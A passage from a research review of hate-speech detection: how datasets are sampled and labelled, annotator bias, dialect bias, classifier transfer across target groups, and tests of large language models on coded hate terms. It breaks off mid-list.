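Here *N* is the number of hateful posts in a dataset and *W* is the number of those that contain a listed hate word. Their dataset scored 14.6%, meaning it had nearly 15 hateful tweets without a listed word for every 100 with one.

Hateful tweets without a listed word were also much harder for classifiers to find. Rahman and colleagues trained three models on most of the dataset and tested them on the rest. The best, based on the language model BERT, found 65 of the 119 hateful tweets that contained a listed word, but only 4 of the 15 that didn't. The other two models found one and two of those 15.

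With only 15 tweets, the exact miss rate means little. The published examples of hate without hate words also attack Republicans and liberals, not ethnic groups. The pool probably also excludes tweets that rely on code words none of the earlier models recognized, because those tweets would score too low to be included.

### Slurs or topics as search terms

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, compared six datasets and showed that keyword searches don't always favour explicit abuse. They roughly estimated how much of the abuse in each dataset was explicit by calculating the share of abusive posts that contained at least one word from a lexicon of abusive words.

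| Dataset | How its makers chose the posts | Abusive posts with an abusive word |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | Random sample with extra abuse added | 76.9% |
| Founta and colleagues, Twitter | Random sample with extra abuse added | 75.9% |
| Razavi and colleagues, various sites | Random sample with extra abuse added | 64.7% |
| Warner and Hirschberg, various sites | Focused on particular topics | 51.3% |
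| Waseem and Hovy, Twitter | Focused on particular topics | 44.4% |
| Kumar and colleagues, Facebook | Focused on particular topics | 32.7% |

The datasets built around topics had more implicit abuse. This doesn't contradict the argument about hate words, because a search for slurs finds posts that contain slurs, while a search for a subject that attracts prejudice also finds stereotypes and sarcasm. Some of the search terms for the Waseem and Hovy dataset, for example, were hashtags about feminism and video games, and more than half of its abusive tweets contained no word from the lexicon that Wiegand and colleagues used. Rahman and colleagues still gave the dataset a relative coverage of zero because its makers had used keywords.

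Wiegand and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the nearly random samples contained so much explicit abuse. It may be more common on social media than implicit abuse, or annotators may notice it more easily. If the second is right, some of the posts labelled harmless in those datasets are implicit abuse that the annotators missed. The comparison can't show which reason is right, and differences between the six sources of text may also have affected the results.

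When posts are collected by topic, a classifier trained on them may learn to detect the topic instead of the abuse. Many tweets in the Waseem and Hovy dataset were sexist remarks about female football commentators. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the dataset and tested it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, although no more than about 5% were.

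In the Warner and Hirschberg dataset, "Hollywood" and "CBS" were among the words that best predicted abuse, because of the prejudice that Jews control the American media. A classifier trained on those posts might catch some antisemitic allusions, but it would also be more likely to flag posts about films. Nearly 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" in the dataset were in abusive posts, so the classifier could easily learn to treat the group's name as abuse too.

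### One author of nearly all the racist tweets

Almost all the racist tweets in the Waseem and Hovy dataset came from a single account. Wiegand and colleagues put its share at 99% (1,915 tweets), and Rahman and colleagues put it at 96%. A classifier could therefore do well at detecting "racism" in this dataset by recognising one person's style and favourite subjects.

According to Wiegand and colleagues, it was by far the most widely used dataset for abusive language at the time. Some research teams had reported better results on it after giving their classifiers information about each tweet's author. Because nearly all the racist tweets came from one account, that information was nearly enough to identify them.

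A classifier trained and tested on different parts of the dataset had an F1 score of 80.5%, averaged over abusive and harmless tweets, but its scores on the other five datasets ranged from 53% to 62%. The researchers recommend testing classifiers on other datasets and limiting the number of posts from any one author. The limit would be particularly useful for rare codes, since a few people may write most of the examples that researchers can find.

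In a later position paper, *Implicitly abusive language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021) argue that existing datasets make implicit abuse difficult to learn. They propose dividing it into subtypes and studying these separately.

### Annotators' knowledge and beliefs

A well-chosen collection is of little use if annotators label the abuse in it as harmless. Annotators' views affect how they rate a post, even when they understand every word of it. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts. Five expressed prejudice against Black people without slurs or swearing, including one that complained there was no white history month. The participants also filled in a questionnaire that measured racist beliefs, such as resentment of minorities or denial that racial inequality exists.

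Participants with more racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so differences in these beliefs could account for about a third of the variation in the ratings. Participants who thought hate speech was harmful gave higher ratings. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post, as in an ordinary labelling project. Those with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings.

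The annotators' own race mattered much less. On average, Black participants rated the five posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white participants rated them 3.59. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts. PsyPost's *Is psychology getting race wrong?* describes a Harvard study that also casts doubt on racial categories as a guide to people's views of racism. Agreement among the study's participants depended largely on how aggressive a tweet's language was. Coded posts are often mildly worded, so they may be among the posts annotators are least likely to agree on.

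These results leave open whether members of a target group are better at spotting codes. None of the five posts in the main experiment by Sap and colleagues used a code, so the participants differed in judgment, not in knowledge. To label "skypes" correctly, an annotator has to know what the word means and consider the attack abusive. Recruiting from the target group may help with knowledge, but a Jewish annotator who has never come across the 2016 code will still miss it. A racist who uses the code will understand it but may call the post harmless.

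Some researchers have general annotators label most posts and people from the target group label the difficult ones. Gunturi, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media*, collected 2,000 posts that were subtly racist towards Black people. When their non-Black annotators disagreed about a label, they used the labels of Black workshop participants. This makes good use of a small number of people with relevant experience, but on its own it can't catch a code that all the general annotators miss, because they don't disagree. Gunturi and colleagues also had workshop participants verify labels, which could catch some of those cases.

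Annotators' views can also affect the finished classifier. Sap and colleagues compared Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts with the racism ratings from their second study. The scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and both correlations are weak, so this is only slight evidence that Perspective reflects some annotators' views more than others'.

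### How a majority vote buries a code

Suppose that 20% of the available annotators know a code. They label an abusive post that uses it as abusive, and everyone else takes it literally and labels it harmless. With three annotators chosen at random, the post gets an abusive label only if at least two of them know the code. If *q* is the share who know it, the probability is:

3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³ = 3 × 0.04 × 0.8 + 0.008 = 0.104

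Only 10.4% of the coded posts get the right label. Using five annotators makes matters worse, since at least three must now know the code:

10*q*³(1 − *q*)² + 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*) + *q*⁵ = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 = 0.058

That is 5.8%. Taking more votes usually makes labels more reliable, but if most annotators are wrong, it makes the wrong answer more certain, as the first two rows of the table show.

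| Share who know the code | Majority of three | Majority of five | At least one of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 48.8% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 78.4% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 93.6% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 99.2% |

If researchers collected 1,000 abusive posts containing the code, about 896 would enter the dataset labelled as harmless. A classifier trained on them would learn, mostly from abusive examples, that the word is safe. More data can help when a code rarely appears, but collecting 10,000 such posts with the same annotators would give the same proportion of wrong labels, because the annotators still wouldn't recognise the code.

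The calculation assumes that annotators who don't know the code always label the post harmless, but many coded posts also contain other hostile words. If 30% of these annotators called the post abusive because of its tone, 44% of all annotators would give the right label, and a majority of three would do so 41% of the time. The calculation also assumes that everyone who knows the code labels the post abusive, but some may not object to it. If a quarter of them didn't, and those who don't know the code still labeled the post harmless, only 15% of all annotators would be right, and a majority of three would be right 6.1% of the time.

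The formula also assumes that annotators are independent. But a labelling company might recruit all three from the same town or age group, so they would tend to know the same codes. If they always knew or missed a code together, the majority would be right 20% of the time. That is better than the 10.4% for independent annotators, but extra votes would not improve it.

If 20% of annotators know the code, at least one of three recognises it in nearly half of the posts, as the last column of the table shows. An easy improvement would be a second look at every post with a single vote for abuse, as in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, which could catch many of these posts. This takes more time, because a single vote may also be a careless mistake or an unusually strict judgment, and the reviewer has to know the code or be willing to look it up.

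Researchers can also keep every vote instead of only the winning label. Sap and colleagues recommend training models to predict the spread of annotators' opinions. In the example, the average vote for a coded post would be 0.2, twice the share of coded posts that a majority labels abusive. That score is still low, but it retains some of what the outvoted annotators knew.

### African American English and reclaimed slurs

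Annotators who don't know a community's language can also label harmless posts as abusive. African American English is a group of varieties of US English common among, though not limited to, Black speakers. It has its own grammar and vocabulary, and some of its ordinary expressions look rude to outsiders.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a separate classifier on each of five Twitter datasets, including those by Waseem and Hovy, Founta's team and Golbeck's team, and one that Davidson had helped to make in 2017. They then ran the classifiers on tweets by people who mostly wrote in African American English and by people whose language was typical of white Americans. A language model had sorted the users using word patterns linked to census data. The table gives some of the results.

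| Training dataset | Label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2017 | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Davidson, 2017 | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Founta, 2018 | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Founta, 2018 | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Golbeck, 2017 | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Waseem and Hovy, 2016 | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Waseem and Hovy, 2016 | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% |

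Nobody had labelled the test tweets, so these figures are not false-alarm rates, and some of the flagged tweets may have been abusive. But Davidson and colleagues expected white-aligned tweets to contain more racist hate speech, since Black Americans are so often its targets. The two classifiers with a general hate speech label instead flagged about twice as many tweets in African American English.

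Part of the gap comes from a reclaimed slur, the form of the n-word that ends in "a", which many Black speakers use casually or affectionately. It appeared in about 2.25% of the tweets in African American English and 0.15% of the others. The classifier trained on the Founta data labelled more than 90% of the tweets containing it as hate speech in both groups. Together, these figures suggest that tweets containing the word account for about 1.9 of the five percentage points between the groups. The same calculation gives 1.2 of the three points for the 2017 Davidson dataset.

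Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, replaced swear words with milder words of similar meaning in about 6,000 tweets in African American English. The share that their classifiers labelled hateful, abusive or offensive fell by roughly 20% to 30%. Four features of the dialect's grammar made little difference, so the classifiers' labels depended more on individual words than on grammar.

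Annotators' attitudes may contribute to these errors. In the second study by Sap and colleagues, conservative annotators gave higher racism ratings to tweets in African American English, especially those containing the reclaimed slur. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found tweets in the dialect. Hiring more Black annotators might therefore reduce the errors less than explaining the dialect to all annotators. Harris and colleagues cite earlier research in which annotators who learned about dialect differences before labelling produced less biased data.

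Hiring committed annotators does not solve the problem either. Davidson and colleagues also tested a dataset that feminist and anti-racist activists had labelled. The classifier trained on it marked 2.3% of the tweets in African American English as sexist, almost twice the rate for white-aligned tweets.

The same datasets can leave Black users with too little protection. The two classifiers trained on data by Waseem labelled at most 0.3% of tweets in either group as racist. Davidson and colleagues suspect this is because most of the racist training examples attacked Muslims. The two common spellings of the n-word appeared in only 14 tweets across both datasets. A model trained on these datasets has little chance to learn to recognise explicit abuse of Black people, and even less to recognise coded abuse, but it learns to associate Black users' language with sexism.

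Gunturi and colleagues describe how platforms have removed posts in which Black users recounted racist remarks, while leaving similar remarks online. These posts often repeat the wording of the remarks, so a toxicity classifier may give both similar scores.

Gunturi and colleagues trained a language model on their 2,000 racist posts and 1,264 posts in which Black users recalled experiencing racism, and it told the two apart with 95.4% accuracy. Real traffic would be harder to sort because most posts are neither racist remarks nor accounts of them. Still, the result suggests that the text often contains enough information to separate the two when the training labels distinguish them.

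## Learning from rare examples: theory and cross-group experiments

Even when annotators label every post correctly, a classifier may learn little about a code that appears in few of its training posts. Training lowers the average penalty over all posts. If coded posts make up 0.2% of the data, a classifier that misses every one of them loses only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. A change that added 0.3 points by classifying ordinary insults better would raise overall accuracy even if it made the classifier miss every coded post.

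### One word in a thousand posts

Suppose a code word occurs in 1,000 training posts, of which annotators have correctly labelled 10 as abusive. Suppose also that nothing else in the posts helps to tell the two uses apart. The model then has to give all 1,000 posts the same score *p*, and the total penalty is:

total loss = −[10 · ln(*p*) + 990 · ln(1 − *p*)]

This is lowest when *p* = 10/1,000, or 1%. The score is accurate, because 1% of the posts containing the word are abusive. But it is far below any threshold a site would use, so the classifier misses all 10.

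A common remedy is to make mistakes on abusive posts cost more. There are 99 harmless posts for each abusive one, so a developer might multiply the penalty for abusive posts by 99. The best score becomes:

*p* = (99 × 10) / (99 × 10 + 990) = 50%

Weighting also raises the score of the 990 harmless posts to 50%, so it doesn't separate them from the 10 abusive ones. A site with a threshold below 50% would flag all 1,000 posts, with a precision of 1%, and a site with a higher threshold would still miss all 10 abusive posts.

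Other words in the post can. Suppose 8 of the 10 abusive posts also contain "deport", as do 20 of the harmless ones. The model can now learn two scores:

| Posts with the code word | Abusive | Harmless | Best score | Best score with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also contain "deport" | 8 | 20 | 29% | 98% |
| Do not contain "deport" | 2 | 970 | 0.2% | 17% |

With weighting and a threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches 8 of the 10 abusive posts and wrongly flags 20 harmless ones. Weighting helps here because the context word already separates most of the abuse from the harmless posts.

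The model still has to learn that "deport" matters, which is hard to do from 10 examples. If 1,000 words unrelated to abuse each occur in 1% of posts, about four of them will appear by chance in at least two of the 10 abusive posts, which makes them look at least 20 times as common in abuse as they really are. With 100 abusive posts, a word would have to appear in at least 20 of them to look that overrepresented, and that would almost never happen by chance.

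Those 100 posts need to be varied, though. If one person wrote them all about one news story, they would share many words unrelated to the code, as the racist tweets in the Waseem and Hovy dataset did. Copying the 10 posts 99 times doesn't help either, because it has the same effect as the weighting and repeats the same accidental words.

A model that has already learned about "deport" from other abuse may need only a few examples of a new code if people use it in familiar kinds of attacks. That earlier learning helps more when abuse of one group resembles abuse of another.

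### From one target group to another

Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, trained classifiers on hate against one group and tested them on hate against others. They used four English datasets whose annotators had recorded the target of each post: Civil Comments, SBIC, HateXplain and Measuring Hate Speech. They included a group only if the datasets contained at least 900 hateful posts about it. Ten groups qualified: women, men, LGBTQ+ people, Christians, Jews, Muslims and Arabs (as one group), and Black, Asian, Latino and white people.

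For each group, the researchers took the same number of hateful posts from each of the four datasets, duplicating some posts where a dataset had too few. They also fixed the share of hateful posts at 30%. Differences between groups were therefore unlikely to come from one dataset's style or from different proportions of hateful posts. They did not match the total amount of data, which ranged from 1,816 training posts for Christians to 27,960 for women.

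They then trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, separately for each group and averaged the results of five runs. F1 often fell from over 70% on the group a model had trained on to under 40% on another. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Trained on hate against | Tested on Asian | Tested on Black | Tested on Latino | Tested on Jewish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 71.5 | 40.2 | 49.9 | 39.4 |
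| Black people | 39.5 | 78.2 | 48.4 | 32.7 |
| Latino people | 44.5 | 39.4 | 68.2 | 35.5 |
| Jews | 20.6 | 21.2 | 18.3 | 79.9 |
| Muslims and Arabs | 40.8 | 38.6 | 40.8 | 57.3 |

A program that flagged every post would have an F1 score of 46% on this mix, and only three of the 16 cross-group results in the table are higher. The models mostly failed by flagging too few posts. The model trained on antisemitic posts, for example, had an F1 score of 20.6% on hate against Asian people. If at least 30% of the posts it flagged were hateful, which flagging at random would achieve, it must have missed at least 84% of the hateful posts.

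Models transferred better between similar kinds of groups. Those trained on hate against Asian, Black or Latino people averaged 44% on the other two groups, but only 25% on women and LGBTQ+ people. When Yoder and colleagues pooled the groups, a model trained on racial and ethnic hate scored 73.7% on religious hate and 41.8% on hate about gender or sexuality. The model trained on religious hate scored 56.3% on racial and ethnic hate, and the model trained on hate about gender or sexuality scored 48.1% on it.

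The strong result from race to religion calls for some caution, because the researchers put posts about groups that fit both categories into both collections, and the test may have included posts the model had already seen. They offer another explanation, that people who attack Jews or Muslims often treat religion and ethnicity as the same thing.

Group names probably explain some of the failure. The harmless posts in each collection either concerned the same group as the hateful ones or had no recorded target. If many had no recorded target, a mention of the group would have been a good sign of hate. A model that relied on the word "Jews" would lose that sign in a post about Asian people.

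But the attacks themselves also differ. Yoder and colleagues looked for the words most typical of hate against each group. Most were names and slurs, but antisemitic posts also used "oven" and "gas", which allude to the Holocaust, and anti-Black posts used "BLM", for Black Lives Matter. A model can't learn the Holocaust allusion from attacks on Latino people. *Hating who?* (Yoder, 2022), a summary for the university's website, calls it an open question how to give classifiers this sort of social knowledge.

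### More examples or more variety

Poor transfer has at least three possible causes. If a model was trained on too few examples of hate against a group, more examples should help. If annotators mislabelled the examples, correcting the labels should help. If a post is ambiguous unless the reader knows its author or setting, neither more examples nor corrected labels would help. For example, if a sentence is abusive in 30% of its uses, the best score a model can give it from the text alone is 30%, however many copies are in the training data.

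Yoder and colleagues doubt that the size of the collections explains much of their result, and their figures mostly support this. The model trained on hate against Jews had the highest F1 score on its own group with 5,080 training posts, while the model trained on hate against women had more than five times as many and scored 70.1%. The model trained on hate against LGBTQ+ people averaged 21% on the other nine groups, below the 27% for the model trained on hate against Christians, which had about a sixth as much data. However, the model for women had the most data and also transferred best, averaging 46%.

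Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of more examples directly in *PersonaHate*. They had eight language models write short monologues about 34 groups in the voices of invented characters, and had six AI systems vote on which monologues were hateful. They then trained a small language model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, on either roughly 2,000 texts about one group or roughly 67,000 about all 34. The test texts came from *HateBench* and were also written by language models.

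| Test group | F1 before training | Trained on that group | Trained on all 34 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 29.2% | 62.5% | 67.1% |
| Black people | 39.3% | 63.4% | 79.6% |
| Average of 12 low-scoring groups | 28.1% | 55.6% | 79.9% |

Two thousand examples about the target group made a large difference. Each group supplied only about 2,000 texts to the larger set, so the further gain came almost entirely from texts about other groups. This is consistent with the earlier experiment, because hate against other groups can be useful when added to examples about the target group, even if it is a poor substitute for them.

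The larger set also had over 30 times as many texts, so this comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran another test, with a different model, DeBERTa-v3, and a fixed number of texts. The paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for this test. With 2,000 texts, going from one group to 34 raised average F1 by 0.4 or 1.8 points, depending on which set is right. With 10,000 texts, going from five groups to 34 raised it by 6.7 or 2.3 points. Variety helped in every case, but much less than the first experiment suggests.

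We can probably learn little from these experiments about codes that existing systems don't know. More than half of the characters came from 4chan posts that Perspective had scored above 0.7 for identity attack, so people who relied on codes that Perspective missed would have been less likely to be included. The six voting systems could also label an unfamiliar code as harmless, since a text counted as hateful only if at least four of them classified it that way.

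A small number of relevant examples can still help a model detect hate speech on new topics. Zhang and colleagues generated 540 texts on six topics that had more recently become common in hate speech, including masks, vaccines and the pandemic abuse of Asian people. Training on these texts raised the F1 score of Llama-3.1-8B on real posts about the topics from 61.0% to 76.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a capable general model without this training, found only 5% of the hateful posts about vaccines and 3% of those about masks, so general knowledge of how people usually express hate was evidently not enough.

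### Correcting the labels

If wrong labels are the main problem, relabelling the same posts should improve a classifier. Almohaimeed et al. (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, tried this on four general datasets. They wrote 500 carefully checked test sentences with GPT-4o's help and trained BERT on each dataset. For each test sentence that BERT got wrong, they found the most similar training posts that carried the label BERT had wrongly predicted. They had GPT-4o relabel those posts, then retrained BERT.

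They tested the result on implicit hate from the *Latent Hatred* collection. Recall rose from 6.4% to 57.3% for BERT trained on the Waseem and Hovy dataset, from 59.8% to 80.0% with the 2017 Davidson dataset, and from 70.1% to 82.0% with HateXplain.

F1 changed much less, going from 0.51 to 0.61, from 0.56 to 0.61 and from 0.62 to 0.61, respectively. This is partly because the test treated explicit hate as a negative example, so flagging it counted as an error. But F1 also fell slightly or stayed about the same, on average, when the researchers tested the relabelled versions on other general datasets, where any harmful post counted as positive. The largest drop was nearly five points, for the Waseem and Hovy dataset. Much of the extra recall may therefore have come from flagging more posts of every kind.

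The researchers also tried deleting the suspect posts instead of relabelling them, and recall rose by a similar amount or more on two of the datasets. Deletion removes correctly labelled posts as well as errors, and it removed nearly half of all posts in the Waseem and Hovy dataset. Since deletion worked about as well as relabelling, the gain in recall is weak evidence that the original labels were wrong. The researchers chose the number of deletion rounds by looking at the results, which probably inflated the scores.

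GPT-4o could correct only the errors it recognised, so a post would stay labelled as harmless if neither the annotators nor GPT-4o recognised its code. Almohaimeed and colleagues acknowledge that language models are still worse than human experts at labelling implicit hate.

Models trained only on implicit hate still missed much of it in other collections. BERT trained on *Latent Hatred* detected 66% and 71% of the implicit hate in two other collections, but models trained on those two detected only 14% and 5% of it in *Latent Hatred*. When the researchers rewrote all the explicit abuse in their general datasets as implicit abuse and added it to the training data, BERT failed to learn from it at all. They suspect that a small model can't recognize what makes such mild sentences harmful.

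### Same training posts, different models

Researchers can also keep the posts and labels fixed and change the model or the way they train it. Muhamad and Sari (2026), in *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability*, used the written explanations in *Latent Hatred* of what many of the hateful tweets imply. They trained BERT to represent a tweet and its implied meaning as similar vectors, and to keep the tweet further from a harmless one that looked confusingly similar. For each tweet, they added a penalty to the usual one:

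extra loss = max(0, *d*(tweet, implied meaning) − *d*(tweet, harmless lookalike) + α)

Here *d* is the distance between two vectors, and α is how much farther away the researchers want the lookalike to be than the implied meaning. If the implied meaning is 0.3 away, the lookalike is 0.4 away and α is 0.2, the penalty is 0.1. It falls to zero once the lookalike is at least 0.5 away.

Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, instead replaced BERT with newer models. The best was NV-Embed, a seven-billion-parameter model already trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The table combines both studies' results. Every model was trained on *Latent Hatred*, and the scores are averages of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts. DynaHate is a collection of sentences people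 wrote to fool a classifier.

| Model | Tested on *Latent Hatred* | Tested on SBIC | Tested on DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 77.7% | 56.9% | 53.3% |
| BERT with implied meanings | 78.3% | 61.4% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.4% | 60.1% | 54.2% |
| NV-Embed | 81.2% | 77.0% | 72.6% |

The two teams didn't split the data in exactly the same way, so small differences mean little. But NV-Embed scored about 20 points higher than BERT on the other datasets, with training labels from the same collection and no information about who wrote a post or where. Ambiguous posts, wrong labels and a shortage of labelled examples therefore can't account for most of BERT's drop. NV-Embed's training before it was given any labelled hate seems to have mattered more. Size alone wasn't enough, since Llama 3 8B is slightly larger than NV-Embed but transferred little better than BERT.

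Cheremetiev and colleagues found no mention of the hate speech datasets in the training details of the models they used. This makes it less likely that NV-Embed was trained on the test posts, but doesn't rule it out, because language models' training data includes large amounts of text from the web.

On *Latent Hatred* itself, NV-Embed was only 3.5 points better than BERT. Wrong labels or ambiguous posts may limit how well any model can do there. Some of NV-Embed's confident "mistakes" were tweets labelled harmless that the researchers thought were obviously hateful. It also missed hateful tweets because it lacked background knowledge, for example about the alt-right. On the same dataset, the researchers' own BERT-based classifier made most of its confident errors on ambiguous tweets, which they thought even people would find hard to classify.

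*Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (Zhao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer between explicit and implicit hate. Its system, CADET, tries to represent a writer's motive, target and style separately. During training, it switches the style from explicit to implicit, or the reverse, and learns to give the same classification. CADET averaged an F1 score of 0.81 when trained on one style and tested on the other, 13% above the best earlier method. This should help with sarcasm or stereotypes that express a familiar prejudice, but is less likely to help with an arbitrary code such as "googles", because a model that can't identify the target can't recognise the motive either.

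Differences in definition can also look like poor transfer. If one dataset counts insults against immigrants as hate and another doesn't, a classifier that learns the first rule perfectly will make mistakes on the second. In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by asking a language model ten narrower questions, such as whether a post dehumanises its target, and learning how each dataset combines the answers. Their method was usually worse than ordinary training when tested on the dataset it was trained on, but held up better on others. One of the ten questions is whether the post targets a protected group, and the language model can't answer that correctly when the post refers to the group by a code the model doesn't know.

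### Posts that need their setting

Some posts are ambiguous without context. "No googles here" could be racist abuse on one forum and a comment about search engines on another.

There is little evidence on how many posts are like this. In *Cracking the Code* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025), three annotators sorted 200 posts from a Chinese dataset by the method used to disguise their meaning, such as irony, puns or community slang. Agreement was only moderate (kappa = 0.43), but people can disagree about whether a phrase is a pun or slang and still agree that it is abusive.

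A better test is to add context and see whether classification improves. Cheremetiev and colleagues cite research in which classifiers got better at detecting hate in replies to news outlets when they were also given the article and the comment above. In their own experiment, they had a language model write up to 150 words of background for each tweet and gave this to a BERT-based classifier. The F1 score rose only from 77.1% to 77.3%. The language model was given only the tweet, so it could explain references covered in its training data but not what the writer was replying to.

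## Tests of large language models on coded terms

A conventional classifier learns a code only from labelled posts, but a large language model's training data may include an explanation of it. Journalists explained the 2016 search-engine code at the time, so training data drawn from much of the web probably includes the coded meaning of "googles".

Defining a code, detecting it in a post and applying a policy to that post are different abilities, and most studies test only one or two of them. A model that can define the coded slur "googles" when asked might still treat "No googles here" as a remark about search engines. It might also detect the code but wrongly flag a person who was warning others about it.

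### Defining a known code

The first large test used GPT-3, which OpenAI has long since replaced. Mendelsohn and colleagues took 480 terms and variants from their glossary and had GPT-3 complete a sentence about what each one means. They wrote 12 versions of the prompt, of which ten began with a definition of a dogwhistle and six included the word "secretly", as in "'cosmopolitan' secretly means". One researcher read all 5,760 answers and checked whether they gave the hidden meaning.

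| | Without "secretly" | With "secretly" |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of a dogwhistle | 8.5% | 29.6% |
| Definition of a dogwhistle | 43.7% | 54.3% |

The 8.5% figure understates GPT-3's knowledge of dogwhistles, because most people asked without context what "bankers" means would also give the ordinary meaning. GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning at least once for 80.3% of the dogwhistles, so it had evidently learned something about most of them. But real posts don't come with hints about which word has a secret meaning. The test also included no harmless terms, so it can't show how often the hints would have led GPT-3 to invent a secret meaning.

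GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning in 56.0% of answers about mainstream politicians' phrases, but in only 29.4% of answers about online slang. The gap was wider when the researchers gave it a definition of dogwhistles and asked it to list examples. Over many attempts, it produced 69.4% of the political phrases in the glossary but only 12.9% of the online terms. The only symbol it produced was the triple parentheses.

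Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have learned the coded meanings from extremists' posts in its training text, or from articles explaining the terms to general readers. They could not tell which mattered more. Learning from articles would help explain the gap, since journalists write more about politicians' phrases than about forum slang. It would also mean that a model learns many codes only after someone has exposed them, when the people who used them may be moving on to others.

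Later models were trained on far more text, but not necessarily on more text of this kind. In *IYKYK*, De Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) point out that developers often remove toxic writing from training data so that models won't reproduce it. They suspect that this removal also makes models worse at interpreting extremist vocabulary, but they did not test it.

Researchers tested how well Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, could define words from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a forum for men who blame women for their lack of relationships. Experts on these communities judged 300 definitions for each forum and each type of prompt. For Incels, 44.7% of the definitions were correct when the prompt contained only the word and a definition of in-group language. With fuller instructions and ten forum posts that used the word, 90.3% were correct.

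Providing ten posts helped less with Stormfront, where 73.5% of the definitions were correct. De Kock and colleagues think this is because its users rely more on acronyms and symbols, which are often hard to work out from context. Asked to translate one Stormfront post, Llama 3.3 correctly expanded "Kigy" as "Klansman I Greet You", but it expanded "KLASP" as "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount" instead of "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle". The wrong answer is plausible enough that a moderator who didn't know the acronym would have had no reason to doubt it.

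Example posts can also mislead a model. The word "apache" is a transphobic meme on one of the forums, but all ten posts the researchers gave the model were about actual helicopters.

### Finding codes in posts

De Kock and colleagues also tested whether seven open models could pick out in-group words. They used a statistical method to select 3,050 candidate words from each forum, and an expert judged whether using each word would suggest that someone belonged to the community. The models then answered the same question about each word. Llama 3.3 did best on both forums.

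| | Stormfront | Incels |
|---|---|---|
| In-group words among the 3,050 candidates | 399 | 1,401 |
| Best F1 score | 64.4% | 80.0% |
| F1 score from flagging every word | 23% | 63% |

The last row follows from the share of in-group words, and it makes the Incels result less impressive. Many of the Incels words were also easy to spot because they shared parts such as "-cel" and "-maxx". When the researchers left out 570 such words, the best score fell to 71.0%.

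Fuller instructions, including the name and ideology of the forum, raised the best scores by about ten percentage points. When example posts were also added, most models found more in-group words but also flagged more ordinary ones. The researchers suspect that the models flagged ordinary words because the prompt said the posts came from an extremist forum. A moderation system that uses information about where a post appeared could make the same mistake.

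In a harder version of the test, the models received a whole post and had to list the in-group words in it. Scores were usually within ten points of those for single words. This task is closer to moderation, but each word still had one label, however it was used. The harmless words, such as "permeated", had no coded sense. A model could therefore do well without being able to tell whether "skypes" means Jews or video calls in a given post. *Silent Signals*, by Kruk and colleagues, tested that ability. In-group words are also not necessarily abusive, since forum members use them to talk about exercise too.

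Mendelsohn and colleagues tested GPT-4 on five real examples. It correctly explained "cosmopolitan" and "inner city" in remarks by two US politicians. It did worse with a message containing "did you see Kyle?", which sounds like the Nazi slogan "Sieg Heil". GPT-4 identified the message as white supremacist, but it did not pick out the phrase and made up a different explanation. Five examples are too few to measure its accuracy, and the researchers had told GPT-4 in the prompt that each message contained a dogwhistle.

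*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested more recent models on Chinese consumer reviews. It gave the models a definition and a few examples of coded language, then had them decide whether each review contained any. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest F1 score. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most coded reviews but flagged more ordinary ones, while Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, was right most often when it flagged a review. Disguised complaints about food are very different from racial abuse, but the result suggests that newer models still trade misses against false alarms when they look for coded language.

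### Applying a policy to a post

Moderation requires interpreting a post and then judging whether it breaks the rules. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) gave eight open models the definition of antisemitism from the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body, as their policy. The definition is widely used, but critics object to some of its examples about Israel. The models applied it to 11,315 English tweets about Jews, Israel and antisemitism from 2019 to 2023. Annotators using the same definition had labelled 1,953 (17%) as antisemitic.

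The researchers compared several prompts. One contained only the definition, and another added the IHRA's examples. A third also told the model to think step by step. The most detailed prompt spelled out five steps:

1. Break the post down to see how the author writes.
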